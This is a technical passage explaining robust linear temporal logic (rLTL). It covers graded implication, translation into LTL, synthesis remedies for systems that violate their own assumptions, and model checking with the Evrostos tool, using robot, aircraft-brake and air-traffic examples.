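The system never grants in any row, so the grade changes only with the clients' requests. Requests also largely determine the grade of any other system that fails the formula. A single grant answers all the requests before it, so the formula fails only if some request has no grant after it, which means that the grants have stopped for good. Bits 2 and 3 then depend only on the requests. If two systems face identical requests and both fail, their grades can differ only when there is a request at every step. In that case, a system that grants at least once gets 0001 and one that never grants gets 0000.

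The grade also doesn't measure speed. Fisman and Sudit want a system that answers requests after two steps to rank above one that takes ninety, but both have the grade 1111 in rLTL.

### Equivalent formulas with different grades

Engineers routinely replace an LTL formula with an equivalent one that is easier to read or that a tool handles better, but in rLTL this can change the grade. For example, □p is equivalent to ¬◇¬p ("there is never a blocked step") in LTL. In rLTL, ⊡p has five possible grades, while ¬◇¬p has only 1111 and 0000.

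Another case involves splitting "until" into a liveness part, which requires something good to happen eventually, and a safety part, which requires that nothing bad happens in the meantime. In LTL, p U q is equivalent to ◇q ∧ (q R (q ∨ p)). The first half requires the lift to arrive. The second requires the robot to wait at every step before it arrives. Suppose the robot waits at step 0, wanders off at step 1, and the lift arrives at step 2. The rLTL grades are:

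- p U q: 0000
- ◇q ∧ (q R (q ∨ p)): 0111

The split version gives 0000 only if the lift never arrives, so it distinguishes a robot that left its post from a lift that broke down. Tabuada and Neider present it as a weaker requirement that is useful in its own right, and it is probably the better choice for many purposes.

Even "and" is affected. Suppose q means that a robot keeps its distance and holds only at even steps, while r means that it stays within the speed limit and holds only at odd steps. Both ⊡q and ⊡r have the grade 0011, so ⊡q ∧ ⊡r does too. But q and r never hold at the same step, so ⊡(q ∧ r) has the grade 0000. The two formulas are equivalent in LTL, but an engineer using rLTL has to decide whether the robot gets credit for meeting its requirements at different steps. The first two bits of the two formulas always agree, so their grades differ only if violations go on forever.

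Fisman and Sudit want a measure of robustness to depend only on which words satisfy a formula, so that equivalent formulas give the same result. Their construction ranks words that consist of a finite beginning followed by a block that repeats forever. Words that satisfy the formula rank above words that don't. Within each group, they classify each position in the repeating block as raising robustness, lowering it or neither. The score is roughly the number of raising positions minus the number of lowering ones, divided by the length of the block. The finite beginning only breaks ties. They also want negating the formula to reverse the ranking, whereas negation in rLTL merges four of the five grades.

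Making grades independent of a formula's wording can take much more computation, because the automaton that classifies the positions can be exponentially larger than the smallest automaton of the same general type for the original formula. rLTL takes less computation because it follows the wording, and the until example suggests that this sensitivity to wording is sometimes an advantage. But it also forces someone who wants useful grades to choose between formulas that people trained in LTL learn to regard as interchangeable.

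### Four LTL formulas for every rLTL formula

Every bit in the examples so far has turned out to be the truth value of an LTL formula. Anevlavis and colleagues show how to obtain the four formulas mechanically. If φₖ stands for the LTL formula that gives bit k of φ, then:

- An atomic proposition stays as it is.
- For "and", "or", "next", "eventually" and "until", one keeps the operator and replaces each part with its own formula for bit k.
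- For ¬φ, all four formulas are ¬φ₁.
- For ⊡φ, they are □φ₁, ◇□φ₂, □◇φ₃ and ◇φ₄.
- For φ R ψ, they are φ₁ R ψ₁, ◇φ₂ ∨ ◇□ψ₂, ◇φ₃ ∨ □◇ψ₃ and ◇φ₄ ∨ ◇ψ₄.

The formula ⊡(p ∨ ⊡q) requires that at every step either the corridor is clear or the robot keeps its distance from then on. Its four LTL formulas are □(p ∨ □q), ◇□(p ∨ ◇□q), □◇(p ∨ □◇q) and ◇(p ∨ ◇q). Both occurrences of "always" weaken together from one formula to the next. The second formula is true exactly when the grade is 0111 or better, so software that supports only LTL can check whether the grade is at least 0111.

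Anevlavis and colleagues showed that the number of distinct subformulas in the translation grows only in proportion to the size of the original formula. Tabuada and Neider had written in 2015 that the number of subformulas could grow exponentially. The translation can still become exponentially long when written out in full, because the rule for implication repeats its parts, but a program can store each repeated part once.

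Every LTL formula has an rLTL counterpart whose first bit equals the original formula's LTL truth value. To construct it, Anevlavis and colleagues replace each φ ⇒ ψ with ¬φ ∨ ψ, push negations inwards until they apply only to atomic propositions, and dot the temporal operators. They have to replace the implications because the first bit of an rLTL implication can differ from the LTL truth value. Pushing negations inwards also turns ¬◇¬p into □p, so the dotted formula can take five grades instead of two. It doesn't help with ⊡q ∧ ⊡r and ⊡(q ∧ r), which contain no negations.

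The two logics are therefore equally expressive. Any set of words that an rLTL grade can define, an LTL formula can also define, and vice versa. Any question about rLTL is thus decidable if the corresponding question about LTL is. An engineer could write the four formulas by hand, but rLTL provides a systematic way to derive them from one. The equivalence between rLTL and LTL depends on LTL being able to express the weaker patterns. In computation tree logic (CTL), the logic for branching futures, no formula expresses "on every path, p holds from some step on". *Robust Computation Tree Logic* shows that adding the five grades to CTL gives a more expressive logic.

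## What a graded implication demands when an assumption breaks

An rLTL specification φ ⇒ ψ needs a rule that combines the assumption's grade a and the guarantee's grade b into a single grade, written a → b. LTL's rule, "not φ, or ψ", would ignore the guarantee's grade whenever the assumption is violated. If someone blocks the corridor for one step, the assumption ⊡p has the grade 0111, its negation has the grade 1111, and the specification is fully true whatever the robot does.

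Tabuada and Neider instead derive the rule from "and", using a standard method in many-valued logic called residuation. They require that, for every grade c,

c ≤ a → b exactly when min(c, a) ≤ b.

So a → b is the highest grade c for which the lower of c and a does not exceed b. There are two cases:

- If a ≤ b, the lower of c and a can't exceed b, because it can't exceed a. Every c meets the condition, and the highest is 1111.
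- If a > b, the lower of c and a is at most b only if c is at most b. The highest such c is b itself.

The implication is therefore fully true if the guarantee's grade is at least the assumption's, and otherwise it has the guarantee's grade.

| Assumption | Guarantee 1111 | Guarantee 0111 | Guarantee 0011 | Guarantee 0001 | Guarantee 0000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1111 | 1111 | 0111 | 0011 | 0001 | 0000 |
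| 0111 | 1111 | 1111 | 0011 | 0001 | 0000 |
| 0011 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 0001 | 0000 |
| 0001 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 0000 |
| 0000 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |

For □p ⇒ □q, LTL accepts 21 of these 25 combinations and rejects only the last four in the top row. rLTL accepts 15. The two logics differ on the six combinations in which the assumption fails and the guarantee fails worse.

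*Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* describes the guarantee's violation as "always proportional" to the assumption's, which overstates what the rule does. The rule sets a threshold and treats all violations of the same grade alike. If a corridor is blocked for one step, a robot can come too close for a billion steps and still satisfy the implication, because both violations have the grade 0111.

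As in LTL, a trolley in the corridor at step 1,000 excuses a robot that came too close at step 0. A designer who objects to this can add the formula ¬p R (p ⇒ q), which requires the robot to keep its distance until the corridor is first blocked. The violation at step 0 then lowers the grade of the combined specification to 0111.

### Four promises in one formula

When ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q has the grade 1111, four LTL implications hold together:

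- □p ⇒ □q: if the corridor is always clear, the robot always keeps its distance.
- ◇□p ⇒ ◇□q: if the corridor is clear for good from some step on, the robot keeps its distance for good from some step on.
- □◇p ⇒ □◇q: if the corridor keeps becoming clear, the robot keeps returning to a safe distance.
- ◇p ⇒ ◇q: if the corridor is ever clear, the robot keeps its distance at least once.

A grade of at least 0111 means that the last three implications hold, at least 0011 the last two, and at least 0001 the last one. Each bit has to include the implications after it because evaluating them separately can produce an invalid grade. With an assumption at 0111 and a guarantee at 0011, only the second implication fails, so separate evaluation would give 1011. Anevlavis and colleagues therefore define each bit as its own implication joined by "and" to the next bit, which gives 0011 in this example.

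In the earlier example, someone left a trolley in the corridor at step 0 and removed it before step 1, so the assumption has grade 0111. The table adds two more robots to the original pair.

| Robot | Grade of ⊡q | □p ⇒ □q in LTL | ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q in rLTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always keeps its distance | 1111 | true | 1111 |
| comes too close at step 0 only | 0111 | true | 1111 |
| comes too close at every other step | 0011 | true | 0011 |
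| never keeps its distance | 0000 | true | 0000 |

rLTL forgives the single slip and rejects the two robots that go on misbehaving after the trolley has gone.

Anevlavis and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The guarantee is that a rolling wheel never brakes unless the pilot presses the pedal, and the assumption is that the power and hydraulic supplies are always normal. They added a fault that makes a pedal sensor periodically miss a press, and let the supplies be abnormal only finitely often. The LTL specification was true because the assumption was false. In rLTL the assumption had the grade 0111 and the guarantee 0011, so the specification had the grade 0011.

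### What a grade below 1111 still guarantees

An implication has a grade below 1111 only when the guarantee has that same grade and the assumption has a higher one. A result of 0011 therefore means that the robot kept its distance infinitely often but also came too close infinitely often. Tabuada and Neider regard this as a second measure of robustness, since the system has missed its target but its behaviour isn't arbitrary.

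The defining condition also implies that if every run of a design gives the implication a grade of at least c, then on each run the guarantee's grade is at least the lower of c and the assumption's grade. For example, if c is 0011 and the corridor is blocked only finitely often, the robot keeps its distance infinitely often. If the corridor is clear at least once but only finitely often, the robot keeps its distance at least once. If c is 0000, we can't conclude anything about the guarantee's grade.

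A result of 1111 can be less informative than a lower one, because it means only that the guarantee's grade is at least as high as the assumption's. The guarantee may still have any grade, including 0000.

The value of the implication also doesn't measure how far the guarantee fell short of the assumption. If the assumption is 1111 and the guarantee is 0001, the guarantee is three grades worse, and the implication is 0001. If the assumption is 0001 and the guarantee is 0000, the guarantee is only one grade worse, but the implication is 0000. An engineer who ranks two designs by this value may therefore prefer the one whose guarantee fell further below its assumption, so it helps to look at the grades of the assumption and the guarantee as well.

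### A correction to the original paper

Tabuada and Neider stated in 2015 that the first bit of an rLTL grade always gives the LTL truth value. For implication, they wrote the first bit as the larger of 1 − V₁(σ, φ) and V₁(σ, ψ), which is the LTL rule. This conflicts with their definition of a → b, and the robot that never keeps its distance is a counterexample. The implication has LTL value 1 for this robot, but its rLTL grade is 0000, whose first bit is 0. Anevlavis and colleagues, including Tabuada and Neider, give the same word in their 2021 paper, where p fails at step 0 and holds ever after, and q never holds.

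The first bit of φ ⇒ ψ is never higher than that of ¬φ ∨ ψ. For a specification such as ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q, a grade of 1111 therefore still implies that the corresponding LTL formula is true, although a lower grade does not imply that it is false. Negation reverses this, so a negated specification can have the grade 1111 when its LTL counterpart is false. For the same robot, ¬(⊡p ⇒ ⊡q) has the grade 1111, while ¬(□p ⇒ □q) is false in LTL.

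Their repair is to rewrite each implication as "not φ, or ψ" first. This preserves the result that the two logics are equally expressive, but it removes the feature rLTL was built for. The formula ¬⊡p ∨ ⊡q has the same grade as ⊡q if the corridor is always clear, and grade 1111 if anyone ever blocks it. All four robots in the table would get 1111.

The correction matters in practice because the 2015 paper said that users could add dots to the operators of an existing LTL specification and still recover its old meaning. An engineer who does this to □p ⇒ □q gets a stricter requirement, and a system that passed before may now fail. The engineer probably wants the stricter requirement, but adding the dots changes the meaning as well as the notation.

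Anevlavis and colleagues proved that φ ⇒ ψ and ¬φ ∨ ψ always have the same grade if the assumption φ contains neither "always" nor "release". Such an assumption can only be graded 1111 or 0000, so only the top and bottom rows of the table apply. They checked 97 formulas from a catalogue of common specification patterns and found no nested implication with "always" or "release" in its assumption. In specifications like these, the graded rule makes a difference only at the outermost level, where the assumption about the environment appears.

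### Things that should keep happening

Many specifications say that if certain things happen infinitely often, certain others must too. For a hospital robot, the assumption might be that the lift keeps coming and staff keep loading parcels, and the guarantee that the robot keeps visiting both wards. The general form is

(□◇p₁ ∧ □◇p₂ ∧ …) ⇒ (□◇q₁ ∧ □◇q₂ ∧ …).

This is the core of a class of specifications called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. Engineers like the class because software can construct controllers for it in time quadratic in the size of the state space, as Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) note in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*.

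In rLTL, ⊡◇p is 1111 if p holds infinitely often, 0001 if it holds at least once but only finitely often, and 0000 if it never holds. Each side of the implication has the same three possible grades. So if the whole implication is graded 1111, the robot keeps visiting both wards as long as every assumed event keeps happening, as in LTL. It also visits each ward at least once if every assumed event happens at least once.

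That second promise is the only addition, and it is weak. Of the nine combinations of grades, rLTL and LTL differ only in the one where every assumed event occurs, at least one of them eventually stops, and the robot never visits one of the wards. If the lift runs for ten years and then breaks down for good, a robot that visited each ward once on its first day, and never again, meets the graded specification in full.

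The rule is more demanding when the specification also contains ordinary "always" conditions, as GR(1) allows. An example is (⊡p ∧ ⊡◇r) ⇒ (⊡q ∧ ⊡◇s), where r means that the lift comes and s that the robot visits the ward. If people block the corridor every few minutes forever but the lift keeps coming, the assumption has the grade 0011, and the guarantee must have at least the same grade. Since ⊡◇s cannot be 0011 or 0111, it has to be 1111. The robot may come too close infinitely often, but it must keep visiting the ward. Bloem and colleagues mention a variant of robust synthesis with the same requirement in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. In rLTL, the requirement follows from the grades and doesn't have to be added separately.

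### Where the rule excuses too much

If the corridor is never clear, the assumption gets 0000 and every robot gets 1111, including one that never keeps its distance. More generally, a robot gains nothing by doing better than the assumption. If someone blocks the corridor once, a robot that always keeps its distance gets the same grade as one that fails to a billion times.

Bloem and colleagues argue for a different ranking in the same paper. In one of their schemes, a system earns 2 points for meeting its guarantee whether or not the assumption holds, 1 point if both fail, and 0 if only the guarantee fails. A controller therefore always scores higher by meeting the guarantee. By this standard, rLTL only partly achieves their goal "Don't be Lazy". A designer can compensate by stating some requirements without any assumption, and "the robot never hits anybody" should probably be stated that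 way anyway.

An assumption that never holds may also be wrong, in which case the specification needs repair. The method in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) detects during execution that an "always" assumption has failed, relaxes it to admit what the robot observed, and searches for new skills that would let the robot complete its original task. rLTL instead leaves the assumption unchanged and requires less of the robot.

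Some assumptions can only be fully met or fully violated, with no grades in between. "The corridor is clear for the first three steps" becomes p ∧ ○p ∧ ○○p, which contains no "always". If one of those steps is blocked, the assumption gets the grade 0000, and the implication is fully satisfied whatever the system does, just as in LTL. Anevlavis and colleagues acknowledge that rLTL cannot count failures over a bounded period written this way.

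Since "and" takes the lowest grade, several assumptions combined get the grade of the worst one. The effect is greatest when a single assumption fails completely. If the specification assumes both a clear corridor and a working lift, and the lift never works, the combined assumption has grade 0000, so the robot needn't keep its distance even in an empty corridor. A designer can avoid this by pairing each guarantee with the assumptions it depends on, as in (⊡p₁ ⇒ ⊡q₁) ∧ (⊡p₂ ⇒ ⊡q₂), although some guarantees depend on every assumption.

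### Breaking one's own assumption

So far, the environment has broken the assumption, but a delivery robot can also break it by parking in a doorway and blocking the corridor. In LTL, one step in the doorway releases the robot from the guarantee forever. In rLTL, the robot no longer has to keep its distance at every step, but from some step onward it must always do so.

The incentive to block the corridor is therefore weaker for a robot that can keep its distance most of the time, but it may be worse for one that can't keep its distance at all. That robot's guarantee has the grade 0000, so the implication gets 1111 only if the corridor is never clear. Blocking the corridor for one step would be enough to satisfy the implication in LTL, but in rLTL the robot has to block it permanently to get 1111.

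Grading alone doesn't solve the problem. Consider again Bloem and colleagues' system that never grants a request, although it should grant each one at the next step if requests never stop and none follows another before a grant. Its rLTL grades depend on what the environment does:

| Requests | Assumption | Guarantee | Implication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0000 | 1111 | 1111 |
| at least one, but finitely many | 0001 | 0111 | 1111 |
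| infinitely many, with infinitely many steps in between | 0011 | 0011 | 1111 |
| at all but finitely many steps, though not at every step | 0001 | 0001 | 1111 |
| at every step | 0000 | 0000 | 1111 |

In the third row, for instance, the requests never stop, but each one follows another that the system has not granted. The assumption and the guarantee both fail at every step with a request and hold at all other steps. The system gets 1111 in every row without ever granting a request, because not granting requests makes the assumption fail at least as badly as the guarantee.

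### Remedies from reactive synthesis

Some synthesis methods use a stricter reading of implication that protects "never do this" guarantees, and this reading rules out the system. Bloem and colleagues point out that a small change to the specification avoids this restriction. If the guarantee requires a grant eventually instead of at the next step, the system can again refuse every request, because it never breaks a "never do this" guarantee. The grades in the table also stay the same.

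A more thorough approach is to use only assumptions that the system cannot break. Bloem and colleagues describe a test by D'Ippolito and colleagues for whether the environment could fulfil the assumption whatever the system did. Software can run this test by swapping the two roles and trying to construct a controller for the environment. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) go further and compute a suitable assumption for a guarantee that no system can enforce alone. They first remove as few of the environment's moves as possible, then require it to take some of the remaining moves fairly. The result should constrain only the environment and be as weak as possible.

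The role-swapping test carries over to rLTL unchanged. If the environment can always make ⊡p fully true, the system cannot force a lower grade. The corridor assumption fails this test because the robot can block the corridor, so the designer should restate p as "nobody except the robot is blocking the corridor". But Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. Some assumptions describe how people or machines respond to the system, and no rewording makes those independent of what the system does.

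Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption unchanged and restrict the system. In their example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze of two rows of three cells, with walls that force both to pass through the middle column. The robot must visit the upper left and lower right cells infinitely often, assuming the obstacle does the same for the lower left and upper right cells. An existing tool, slugs, produced a strategy in which the robot waits for the obstacle to move up, drives into the lower left cell and stays there forever. The obstacle can't return to that cell, so the assumption fails and the robot has met its specification.

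Under the graded rule, this robot violates the specification. The obstacle started in the lower left cell and can still reach the upper right one, so the assumption can have the grade 0001. The robot never visits the upper left cell, so the guarantee, and therefore the implication, has the grade 0000. The implication would have the grade 1111 if the robot visited each of its cells once and only then blocked the obstacle.

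Majumdar and colleagues rule out both robots by requiring the system to be non-conflicting, meaning that after any finite history, the environment must still have some way to fulfil its "infinitely often" assumptions. With this requirement, their algorithm produces a robot that takes turns with the obstacle. It needs four nested loops instead of the usual three, but its running time still grows quadratically with the number of states.

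No rLTL formula can express this requirement. An LTL or rLTL formula describes one run at a time, so if it holds on every run of a system, it still holds after some runs are removed. Removing runs can break the non-conflicting requirement, because it depends on what could still happen, while a grade depends only on what did happen in a run. Majumdar and colleagues give a system that meets the requirement because a desired state stays reachable from everywhere. They then keep only one run, which circles forever without visiting that state, and the requirement fails.

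A designer can still impose such a requirement alongside an rLTL specification. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) provide a sufficiently general method in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*. Their example is a flight stabilizer that adds small forces to the pilot's and must keep jitter low if the pilot's inputs are well behaved. It could avoid this obligation by adding forces that provoke the pilot into bad inputs. To prevent this, they use conditions of the form "from every point that a run can reach, some continuation satisfies both the assumption and the guarantee". Combining seven conditions, some of this form and some about all runs, gives 128 specifications, but only 15 differ in meaning. The method constructs a controller that reaches the highest available level of cooperation and moves to a higher one if the environment helps.

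Their method accepts any condition on runs that a finite-state machine can check, which includes every condition on an rLTL grade. In the worst case it takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary LTL synthesis does. But the condition needs adapting for an "always" assumption, because once anybody has blocked the corridor, no continuation satisfies □p. A natural replacement, based on the second bit, is to require that from every point some continuation satisfies both ◇□p and ◇□q. This stops the robot from parking in the doorway forever, but it can still park there for a thousand steps, and the graded rule then allows any finite number of violations.

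## Checking which grade a system guarantees

A grade describes a single run, but an engineer usually wants to know about every run that a design allows. Model checking algorithms answer such questions. The engineer supplies a model with finitely many states, the possible moves between them, and the atomic propositions that hold in each state. LTL model checking determines whether every run of the model satisfies the formula, while rLTL model checking finds the lowest grade of any run, which is the grade the system guarantees.

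The grade a system guarantees for ⊡p depends on which loops the model contains. In the corridor example, a state is blocked if p is false in it.

| Every run has at least the grade | if the model contains no |
| --- | --- |
| 1111 | reachable blocked state |
| 0111 | reachable loop that passes through a blocked state |
| 0011 | reachable loop made up only of blocked states |
| 0001 | endless run that is blocked from step 0 on |

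If a run can return to a blocked state, some run returns to it infinitely often, so the guaranteed grade is at most 0011. A result of 0111 therefore means that blockages occur only in states that no run can revisit, such as those in a start-up phase.

The guaranteed grade is the grade of the worst run, however unlikely that run is. It also has to be computed for the whole formula. Suppose a model has two runs. In the first, the assumption and the guarantee both have the grade 0011, so the implication has the grade 1111. In the second, the assumption has 1111 and the guarantee 0111, so the implication has 0111. An engineer who checked the two parts separately would get 0011 for each and might conclude that the implication is fully true, but the model guarantees only 0111.

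### An automaton that tracks grades

LTL model checkers usually turn the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite words and accepts a word if it can pass through marked states infinitely often. They combine this automaton with the model and search for a counterexample, which is a run that both allow.

Tabuada and Neider adapt this method to five values. Each state of their automaton assigns a grade to every subformula, as a guess about the rest of the word. The transitions check each guess against the next one. For ⊡φ, they enforce four rules:

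- bit 1 now = the smaller of bit 1 of φ now and bit 1 of ⊡φ at the next step
- bit 2 now = the larger of bit 1 of ⊡φ now and bit 2 of ⊡φ at the next step
- bit 3 now = the smaller of bit 4 of ⊡φ now and bit 3 of ⊡φ at the next step
- bit 4 now = the larger of bit 4 of φ now and bit 4 of ⊡φ at the next step

If the corridor is blocked for two steps and then clear forever, the correct guesses for ⊡p are 0111, 0111, 1111, 1111 and so on, and they obey all four rules. The rules for bits 2 and 3 reuse bits 1 and 4, which the state already contains, so the automaton does not have to store additional values and needs fewer states.

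The rules alone can't catch every wrong guess. If the corridor is blocked forever, guessing 0111 at every step still obeys them, because bit 2 can be 1 at each step as long as it is 1 at the next. A 1 in bit 2 means that the corridor will eventually stay clear, which never happens. The rules also allow a guess that is too low, such as 0111 at every step when the corridor is always clear.

Acceptance conditions rule out both cases. One forbids bit 2 of ⊡p from staying 1 forever while bit 1 stays 0, and another forbids bit 1 from staying 0 forever while p holds. Together, the rules and the acceptance conditions allow exactly one sequence of guesses for each word, and that sequence gives the true grades.

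The automaton has a separate starting state for each grade and accepts a word only from the state for that word's grade. To check whether every run has at least the grade 0011, the algorithm searches for a run that the automaton accepts from the starting state for 0000 or 0001. The usual LTL method of negating the formula wouldn't work because negation in rLTL turns all four failing grades into 1111. Repeating the search for lower and lower grades finds the highest grade the model guarantees in at most four searches.

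For a formula with n distinct subformulas, the automaton has up to about 5ⁿ states, compared with about 2ⁿ for LTL. With ten subformulas, these bounds are almost 9.8 million and 1,024. Practical tools often build much smaller automata, but the difference is large enough to matter. The search time grows in proportion to the number of states in the model, as it does for LTL.

### How four LTL checks can replace one large one

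The obvious alternative is to translate the rLTL formula into its four LTL formulas and use an ordinary model checker, but implication makes these formulas longer. The formula for each of an implication's first three bits includes the formula for the next bit, so the formula for bit 1 contains four implications. Negation makes this worse because all its bits depend on bit 1 of the negated formula. Even the last bit of ¬(p ⇒ (q R r)) therefore requires all four bits of the implication inside.

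Anevlavis and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation for a large fragment of rLTL. In this fragment, the assumption of a nested implication cannot contain "always" or "release". Such an implication φ ⇒ ψ has the same grade as "not φ, or ψ", so its bits do not depend on one another. The fragment also allows one outermost implication with any assumption, such as ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q.

The outermost implication still links its bits, but the algorithm handles this by checking them in order, from bit 4 to bit 1. For ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q, it first checks ◇p ⇒ ◇q. If this fails on some run, the grade is 0000 and the algorithm stops. If it holds on every run, the algorithm can leave it out of the formula for bit 3 and check only □◇p ⇒ □◇q. It continues with ◇□p ⇒ ◇□q for bit 2 and □p ⇒ □q for bit 1. A result of 0000 takes one check, 0001 takes two, 0011 takes three, and 0111 and 1111 take four.

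Each check needs an automaton with at most about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ · 3ᵏ states, where k is the number of "always" and "release" subformulas. The 3 comes from patterns such as ◇□p. An automaton that tracks both □p and ◇□p needs only three of the four combinations of truth values, because □p can't be true while ◇□p is false.

For ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q, which has five subformulas, the bounds are as follows:

| Method | Bound on the number of states |
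| --- | --- |
| LTL, for □p ⇒ □q | 2⁵ = 32 |
| rLTL, with the full LTL translation of "at least 0111" | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |
| rLTL, with the five-valued automaton | 5⁵ = 3,125 |
| rLTL, with the method for the fragment | 2³ · 3² = 72 for each check |

The restriction excludes few published formulas. More than 95% of the formulas in the Büchi Store, an open collection of LTL formulas and automata, belong to the fragment once the dots are added. So do the 97 specification patterns mentioned earlier, although Anevlavis and colleagues first had to rewrite those that use "weak until", a version of "until" in which the awaited event may never happen. Two definitions of this operator are equivalent in LTL, but only the one based on "release" has the intended meaning in rLTL.

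As of 2021, it was unknown whether formulas outside the fragment are harder to check. Anevlavis and colleagues knew of no proof that checking rLTL must take more computation than checking LTL, and they list finding such a lower bound as an open problem.

### Evrostos and the aircraft brakes

Anevlavis, Neider and colleagues (2019) presented Evrostos, the first tool for checking rLTL formulas. It translates an rLTL formula into LTL formulas and passes them one at a time to an existing model checker. The first version used NuSMV, and a later one can also use SPIN, so engineers can keep models they have already written for either program.

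The aircraft brakes from the previous section are the main demonstration in the 2021 paper by Anevlavis and colleagues. The model follows an aerospace industry document that works through the design of a brake system for two landing gears with four wheels each. The specification is ⊡a ⇒ ⊡¬b, where

- a means that both power supplies are on, both hydraulic pumps have power, and both hydraulic supplies are at their normal value of 10
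- b means that the left pedal is not pressed, although the wheel is rolling, the aircraft is moving and the brakes are applying force

The original model is correct. With the faulty pedal sensor and supplies that fail only finitely often, the results are:

| Formula | LTL | rLTL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the assumption, "always a" | false | 0111 |
| the guarantee, "always not b" | false | 0011 |
| the implication | true | 0011 |

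Anevlavis and colleagues report no running times for this case.

An engineer who relied on the LTL result for the implication would miss the fault. But LTL returns "true" here only because every run in the scenario breaks the assumption or meets the guarantee. If the model had included a run with normal supplies on which the faulty sensor caused unwanted braking, the LTL check would have failed. Checking the guarantee by itself in LTL also reveals the problem, as the table shows. Unlike these LTL checks, the rLTL check shows that the unwanted braking can continue forever after the supplies have returned to normal. An engineer could find this out in LTL by checking ◇□a ⇒ ◇□¬b, but would have to think of checking that formula.

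The 2019 paper uses a model of an air traffic control system that NASA was developing. One of its controllers, TSAFE, takes over when a potential collision is less than three minutes away. The specification requires TSAFE to keep giving up control of an aircraft if alerts for it eventually stop. Anevlavis and colleagues introduced a bug that makes TSAFE keep control forever once triggered, in airspace so crowded that alerts never stop. The specification is true in LTL because its assumption is false, but Evrostos returns 0001.

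This grade correctly shows that the controller is faulty, but the single 1 isn't evidence that it ever worked properly. TSAFE never gives up control after taking it, so the only steps at which it isn't in control come before it first takes over. The grade would be the same for a controller that worked properly for years before getting stuck. Fisman and Sudit, by contrast, would rank a requirement that holds for 10,000 steps before failing forever above one that holds for three.

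### How specifications fail in practice

To see which grades occur in practice, Anevlavis and colleagues checked 160 formulas from the RERS Challenge, a competition for verification tools. The table compares these results with their 2019 results from 24 checks on two versions of the air traffic model and nine on a model of a telephone system.

| Guaranteed grade | RERS formulas (160) | Air traffic and telephone checks (33) |
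| --- | --- | --- |
| 1111 | 86 | 14 |
| 0111 | 22 | 0 |
| 0011 | 41 | 6 |
| 0001 | 7 | 12 |
| 0000 | 4 | 1 |

In LTL, all the results below the first row would be "false". The four RERS formulas with the grade 0000 can't have an intermediate grade. Anevlavis and colleagues conclude that a specification rarely fails catastrophically, and that a weaker version usually still holds.

The 2019 results are less encouraging, because 12 of the 19 failures have the second-lowest grade and none has the highest failing grade. The form of the formulas may also explain why 0000 is so rare. Many have the form "always, if this happens, that must follow". As in the example of requests and grants, such a formula can get 0000 only if the triggering event occurs at every step. If the event occurs at every second step, even a system that never responds gets 0011.

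The grade 0111 is probably the most useful for finding a fault. Anevlavis and colleagues interpret it to mean that the requirement holds with a delay. Because the violation can't recur forever, the designer can concentrate on the parts of the model that a run permanently leaves.

### Running times

On the air traffic models, an rLTL check took 66.3 seconds on average and an LTL check took 26.3 seconds. The slowest rLTL check took 727 seconds, and the slowest LTL check took 291 seconds. For individual formulas, the rLTL check took between 1.6 and 6.6 times as long as the LTL check. The checks ran on a 2012 laptop, so the ratios are more informative than the times.

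Low grades take less time to establish because the algorithm stops earlier. In the telephone system, the five formulas graded 0001 took at most 1.5 times as long to check as in LTL, while the only formula graded 1111 took about 3.5 times as long.

Anevlavis and colleagues summarize the extra time differently. They treat the LTL time as 2ⁿ, write the rLTL time as 2 to the power ζn, and calculate ζ. A value of 1 means no extra time, and the theoretical limit for the fragment is about 1.58. The 2021 paper reports an average of 1.058 and a maximum of 1.122. Even a ζ of 1.1 means that checking a formula with 20 subformulas takes four times as long in rLTL as in LTL. The 2019 paper gives values of up to 1.35 for the same runs, presumably because it counts the length of a formula differently. The plain ratios are easier to interpret, and they suggest that if checking a formula in LTL is feasible,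 checking it in rLTL usually is too.

A further experiment tested how checking time grows with the length of the formula. It used a model of ten dining philosophers, a standard example of processes that compete for shared resources. The specification was that if each of n philosophers who keeps being ready also keeps eating, then the first philosopher eats. As n rose from 1 to 9, the rLTL and LTL times grew in the same way, with rLTL slightly slower. The specification had to be rewritten without nested implications to fit the fragment. Its guarantee contains no "always", so the whole formula can only have the grade 1111 or 0000. The experiment therefore shows how long rLTL checking takes on long formulas but gives no evidence that the intermediate grades are useful.

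### "Pick any two for free"

Besides having only two truth values, LTL can't express "p holds at every even step" or require a response within some fixed but unspecified time. Linear dynamic logic (LDL) can express the first requirement by using regular expressions to select the steps at which p must hold. Prompt-LTL can express the second with the operator "promptly", which means "within k steps". The designer can leave k open and check whether some value works.

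*Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* combines rLTL with each of these logics. Its subtitle, "Pick any Two for Free", refers to robustness, greater expressiveness and time bounds. "For free" means that model checking and synthesis for any two of them have the same asymptotic complexity as for LTL. As with LTL, an algorithm can turn each formula into a Büchi automaton of at most exponential size. Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics*, likewise describes rLTL as adding robustness without increasing the complexity of model checking and synthesis. These results are compatible with the difference between 2ⁿ and 5ⁿ because both are exponential, but a user may still have to wait several times as long.

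Adding time bounds also has a cost that has nothing to do with computation. Suppose two computers must always synchronize promptly. The five grades then mean:

- 1111: from any step, the next synchronization is at most k steps away.
- 0111: this is true from some step on.
- 0011: the computers synchronize infinitely often.
- 0001: they synchronize at least once.
- 0000: they never synchronize.

The number k matters only for the two highest grades. If the waiting times grow without limit, the grade is 0011 for every k. A more serious limitation is that the combined logic has no implication and allows negation only on atomic propositions. These restrictions are meant to keep the logic decidable, but they exclude the graded "if assumption then guarantee" that motivated rLTL.

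The combination with LDL keeps implication. It needs a different proof, which builds automata directly from the formulas. The proof for time bounds instead translates formulas into Prompt-LTL. Neither method extends easily to a logic with all three features, and the paper leaves open whether such a logic would still have automata of at most exponential size.

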